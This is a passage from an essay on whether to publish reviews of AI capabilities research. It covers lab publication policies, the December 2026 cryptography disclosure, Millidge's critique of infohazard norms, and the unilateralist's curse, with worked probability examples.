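Safety researchers are more likely to have thought about acceleration. For *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruiting nearly all of them through posts on two forums. They generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research if it has some chance of advancing capabilities. Even so, more than 60 percent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio suspects they think capabilities research is moving so fast that alignment work adds little to it.

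The same researchers wrongly expected their peers to see capabilities work as incompatible with alignment work. A compiler who keeps the list private to avoid upsetting other safety researchers may be overestimating how much publishing it would upset them.

### Policies at laboratories and institutes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AGI, once had one of the strictest policies on releasing research. In 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. By the end of 2020, its leaders thought the research they had been protecting had largely failed. The secrecy therefore probably kept little of value from AGI developers, and it may have deprived MIRI of some useful criticism. Since 2024 MIRI has put most of its effort into warning governments and the public about AI, which it has to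 do openly.

Conjecture, an AI startup in London, published its internal policy on sharing information in 2022. The policy sorted information by whether staff could share it with anyone, only within a particular group, or only with named individuals. In 2023 Conjecture was still noting on some public posts that they had passed a review under this policy. There is little public information about how the company applies the policy today.

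Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, according to *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues. Its choices were more mixed in late 2026, when it published its loss curve but removed details from METR's assessment.

Google DeepMind became more secretive in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that other outlets summarized. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members before publishing. One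 researcher couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. According to the blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind defended the changes by saying that they told researchers early on what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

### Safety or commercial advantage?

A company may keep a paper secret to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge or to stay ahead of its rivals. We can learn more about its motives from cases where the two aims conflict.

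Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that DeepMind reportedly held back work in which Google's own models performed worse. Fear of speeding up AGI is an unlikely reason, because publishing a poor score wouldn't have shown rivals how to build better AI. Google was also slow to publish safety information. It had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but Fortune (2025) reports that it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, the document explaining how a developer built and tested a model. A simplified six-page version followed three weeks later.

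For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves. Interviewees mentioned competitive advantage as a reason in 12 interviews, a shortage of computing power in ten, and security or the spread of capabilities in only six.

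These were predictions about models, so they don't explain why companies withhold papers. But they are a reason not to assume that whatever companies keep secret must be dangerous. A company may keep a paper secret because it would help a competitor sell a better chatbot, which is little evidence about whether a review of similar public papers would make AGI arrive sooner.

Whom a company tells about a withheld result can also help show why it withheld it. A company concerned about safety still has reason to share the result with officials or outside experts who can reduce the danger, but one with purely commercial motives gains nothing by telling them.

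### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about findings they were mostly keeping secret. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries. They had already told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

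This was enough information for defenders to act on. Both companies said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. A bank can also switch without knowing which older standards are weak or why, whereas an attacker would need the details. Attackers did learn from the announcement that there was something to find, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. But since two companies had found weaknesses independently, others might well find them too, and silence would have left the public unprepared.

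The secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge the threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that two companies and a few officials are becoming the only people who know where the internet's cryptography fails. Outsiders were left to interpret two government notices from December 2. Three agencies, including the National Security Agency, said in one notice that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but in the other the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Bitcoin owners couldn't tell whether the findings affected the mathematics that protects their money.

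Safety was probably the companies' main motive, because they went to the government first and began replacing their own systems early. But secrecy also kept rivals from learning how the models had found the weaknesses, so the companies didn't have to choose between safety and commercial advantage.

Partial release is harder for an AGI review than for cryptography research. A vague warning works in cryptography because users can switch to a replacement that already exists, but safety researchers still have to invent their solutions and may need the technical details to do so.

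### Three questions to ask about a review

Researchers weighing whether to release information ask whether it helps safety more than capabilities, whether it is new to its likely readers, and whether a less detailed version would do as much good.

It is hard to judge whether a whole review helps safety more than capabilities, but easier to judge each paper. For each of the 50 papers, the compiler could write down something a safety researcher might do differently after reading it. For example, a paper on long-term memory might lead someone to redesign a monitor. If the compiler can't think of anything for a paper on making training 3 percent cheaper, they could leave that paper out with little loss to safety.

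Some safety researchers also ask whether capabilities researchers will publish the same idea anyway before AGI arrives. If so, a safety researcher can wait and do other useful work in the meantime. Waiting does little harm if there is plenty of other work to do, and even less if the idea turns out to be wrong.

The compiler of a literature review could show the paper titles to a few engineers to find out what is new to readers. If the engineers already know 45 of 50 papers, publishing those 45 would tell engineers like them very little, so the compiler can concentrate on the other five. Engineers at the leading companies may not be free to say what they know, but a recently departed employee or a well-informed academic could still recognise most of the papers.

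How much detail to include matters most when readers need different things. An official deciding whether to regulate models that learn after release needs to know how well they learn, but not which of six methods works best. Leaving out the methods' names therefore makes the review less useful to engineers but not to the official. It can also hinder safety researchers, who may have to reproduce a method to study its dangers.

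### Millidge's criticism

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who used to work at Conjecture, thinks safety researchers call far too many things information hazards. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Millidge, 2023), he says that people should use the term only when they have strong evidence for all of the following:

- The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at a leading conference.
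- It works in real AI systems at scale.
- Machine learning researchers don't already know about it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

Almost no literature review would meet these conditions. The papers it covers are public, most have never been tested at scale, and at least some are usually relevant to safety. Millidge still accepts that real hazards exist, and says that someone who discovers a completely new way to train AI 100 times faster should generally not share it.

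Millidge's main complaint is that secrecy prevents feedback. People who think they have had a dangerous idea don't show it to critics, and they rarely search the literature because they don't plan to use the idea. He has often heard of ideas that were supposedly too dangerous to share, but when he was told what they were, he found that they had been public for years and had worked poorly. A good review of capabilities research would have let these people look up their idea and see that it was old.

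An apparent gap in the literature can also be misleading. Academics struggle to publish negative results, so several PhD students may have tried and abandoned an idea that looks untried. A list of "neglected" methods could easily be full of such failures.

Millidge thinks the habit also depends on a mistaken picture of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem and everyone else matters little. In almost every field, he says, progress comes from many people building on one another's work. If advances in deep learning had been shared only with the experts of 2012, most later contributors could never have entered the field. He expects safety research to need the same wide participation. He doubts that a small circle of trusted insiders could replace it, because they would be overwhelmed with requests to judge ideas and most new insights would come from outside the circle.

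This argument is persuasive about individual ideas, but reviews may still carry some risk. If deep learning advanced quickly because knowledge spread to thousands of newcomers, a review that helps more newcomers enter the field could speed up capabilities too. Someone who accepts Millidge's view should therefore worry less about one brilliant reader than about how many people read the review and start contributing.

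Other safety researchers reply that single insights sometimes matter a great deal. Claude Shannon, for example, worked out most of the central results of information theory himself, apparently years ahead of anyone else. Once someone has had such an insight, many people can work out its consequences at the same time. These researchers also object to Millidge's condition that an idea must already work at scale. An early version of a new approach might do worse than existing systems until somebody invents its missing parts, and by the time it met the condition, it would be too late to keep it quiet. They add that an idea is more dangerous when it comes from a famous researcher or with working code, because people are more likely to act on it.

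Claiming to have a dangerous secret can also raise a person's status. Millidge notes that nobody can check the claim, so there's no penalty for exaggerating it. He has even seen people avoid sharing public papers because they worried the information was dangerous.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five people could each compile much the same AGI review, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each of them has a 20 percent chance of misjudging it as safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 percent. The chance that at least one of them publishes is therefore:

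1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

If five researchers could each publish a harmful review, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of correctly deciding not to, the review still comes out about two times in three. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The risk grows with the number of people able to publish, from 36 percent with two people to about 99 percent with 20. AI tools that write surveys increase that number, so the curse is stronger for reviews than it used to be.

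Wasil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies. Even if 90 percent of the groups trying to build AGI are careful, the careless 10 percent may be the most likely to build and release powerful models, and information that anyone can use helps them too.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. Suppose the review would do more good than harm, but each of the five has a 20 percent chance of misjudging it as dangerous. If any one of them can block it, they also have a 67 percent chance of wrongly withholding it. DeepMind's researchers may face a similar problem when they have to persuade several colleagues. If three people must all approve a harmless paper and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting, they block it 49 percent of the time.

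A majority vote makes both mistakes much less likely, because at least three of the five have to be wrong at once:

| Who decides? | Chance of publishing a harmful review | Chance of withholding a useful review |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five people can publish | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority of the five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Any one of the five can veto | 0.03% | 67% |

The best rule also depends on how common harmful reviews are and how much damage they do. Suppose 10 of every 100 reviews are harmful, and each of the other 90 does one unit of good. If each harmful review does five units of harm, letting anyone publish gives a total of about 56 units of good, a majority vote about 82, and a veto about 29. A veto does better than a majority vote only if a harmful review does more than about 96 times as much harm as a useful one does good. That might be true of instructions for making a deadly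 virus, but it seems unlikely for most lists of public papers.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Five safety researchers who have read the same blog post might all make the same mistake. If they always did, every rule would fail 20 percent of the time, and voting would not reduce errors. The compiler would do better to ask people with different backgrounds, such as an engineer, an alignment researcher and someone who works on policy.

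A vote also can't bind people who didn't take part. But the compiler can find out whether others have considered a similar review and decided against it. If four well-informed people have each kept one private because they thought it was dangerous, the fifth has a strong reason to reconsider. The lack of published reviews isn't evidence of danger if people just didn't think one was worth the trouble.

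### Between posting and silence

Someone compiling a review can get some of its benefits without releasing all of it to everyone at once. Several ways of doing this also make it easier to correct a mistake.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams. Before publishing research or sharing a model, staff would fill in a questionnaire about how the release might contribute to a catastrophe. Someone compiling a literature review independently has no such board but could send a draft to a few outside reviewers. Lin and colleagues want journals and conferences to review surveys more strictly to keep out poor work, but a survey could pass this review without anyone considering whether it was dangerous.

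Researchers can also restrict who sees their work. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), which deals with the study of whether AI systems could have experiences, recommends sharing knowledge with the public as far as possible but limiting sufficiently sensitive information to vetted experts and authorities. Woodside was less strict: he posted his list on a forum where most readers already cared about AI risk.

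The larger the group, the harder it is to keep a review private. If 40 people receive it and each has a 2 percent chance of passing it on, the chance of a leak is about 55 percent, compared with about 10 percent for five people. A leaked list of public papers would rarely be a disaster, though, and may reach fewer people than an open post would.

Secrecy can also give too much influence to those with access to the information. Some people who work on biological risks complain that newcomers have to defer to a few senior figures because they never hear the reasoning behind important decisions. If only a small circle could read a review of AGI progress, other safety researchers might have to accept its conclusions without checking them.

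Keeping a review private at first leaves the option of publishing it later. Nonlinear, an organization that helps start new charities, made a set of summaries and reading recommendations about information hazards for its own staff, then decided it was worth sharing publicly. Wasil and colleagues point out that releasing information is usually irreversible, while withholding it is not. But a review of a fast-moving field loses value every month, and a compiler who waits a year to publish can't recover that value.

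Delaying publication by six months only modestly reduces the effect on AGI timelines. In the earlier example, the list redirected 20 researchers when AGI was three years away, and AGI arrived about 1.1 days sooner. If the compiler publishes six months later, those researchers have two and a half years to contribute instead of three, so AGI still arrives about 0.9 days sooner. A delay would help more if the developers found most of the papers on their own in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting authors who wait by storing their findings in private repositories with a record of the date, much as Breit's committee let physicists keep their original dates.

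Replacing ranked techniques with broad trends may be the most useful change to a review. "Several methods now let models remember a conversation from a month ago" is enough to warn someone building a monitor. "Method C works best, especially when combined with method F" mostly adds detail that a developer would want. The author could leave the ranking unpublished and share it with a safety researcher who explains why they need it.

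*Model evaluation for extreme risks* describes an even more limited form of release for AI companies. They would tell one another when a model had passed certain thresholds of dangerous capability, and wait until they released the model to say more. The thresholds could be high, so that companies didn't reveal every small improvement. Detailed results might lead a rival to rush out its own product or cut back on safety work to catch up. The paper suggests reporting alignment problems promptly, because other companies might be about to make the same mistake. These reports would describe the model's training only roughly, unless a particular training method was causing the problem.

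Companies may be willing to share information about risks even while competing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may find it in its own interest to warn others, so that they can reduce the risk too.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that people can train models on the questions used to test for dangerous abilities, and can reuse the techniques that testers invent to bring those abilities out. The maker of a progress tracker could therefore publish a score but withhold the test questions and any unusual techniques used to get it. Readers would then find it harder to check the score.

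### Two invented reviews

Suppose one author writes a survey of benchmark trends for policymakers. It shows how AI systems' scores on 12 public tests changed over three years, explains in plain language what each test measures, and says which scores are unreliable. Another author writes a ranked list of 20 neglected training methods, with 30 suggestions for combining them. The three questions have very different answers for the two reviews:

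| Question | Benchmark survey | Ranked list of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Does it help safety more than capabilities? | Probably, because officials can use it to plan | Probably not, because developers can use it directly |
| Is it new to likely readers? | Yes to officials, but not to most engineers | Yes, if the methods really are neglected |
| Would less detail do as much good? | Yes, it can leave out how testers got the best scores | Mostly, because a summary of trends would warn safety researchers |

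The survey would do little to redirect researchers. If it led two engineers to move to slightly more useful projects, each adding 0.2 of an average researcher's work, AGI would arrive about half an hour sooner in the earlier example. The greater risk is that a government or investor reads the survey as proof that AGI is near and spends much more on developing it. The author can reduce that risk by explaining that high test scores don't always mean an AI system can do the corresponding job. Someone who knows the tests well should check the draft, since an error could mislead officials. After that check, there is a good case for publishing the survey openly and without delay.

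Most of the risk from the ranked list comes from the combinations, which may not appear in any of the original papers. Suppose each of the 30 untested combinations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by 60 days. Together they bring it forward by 1.8 days on average. If the author then tries one in a small model and it works well, raising its chance to 1 in 50, that combination alone accounts for 1.2 days. Running an experiment can therefore make a review much more dangerous, even though it's also the best way to find out whether the review is any good.

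Before deciding what to publish, whoever wrote the ranked list could ask an experienced engineer whether people have already tried the methods. This would address much of Millidge's complaint about secrecy, because someone able to criticise the ideas would see them. If the engineer recognises most of the methods as old failures, the writer may decide the list isn't worth publishing. If several look promising, the writer could publish a summary of the trends, show the ranking to the few safety researchers who need it, and keep the combinations private.

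The author's reputation also matters. Developers will probably ignore the list if an unknown student posts it without experiments. But if a well-known researcher posts it with code and good results for the top three combinations, engineers at several companies might try them within days.
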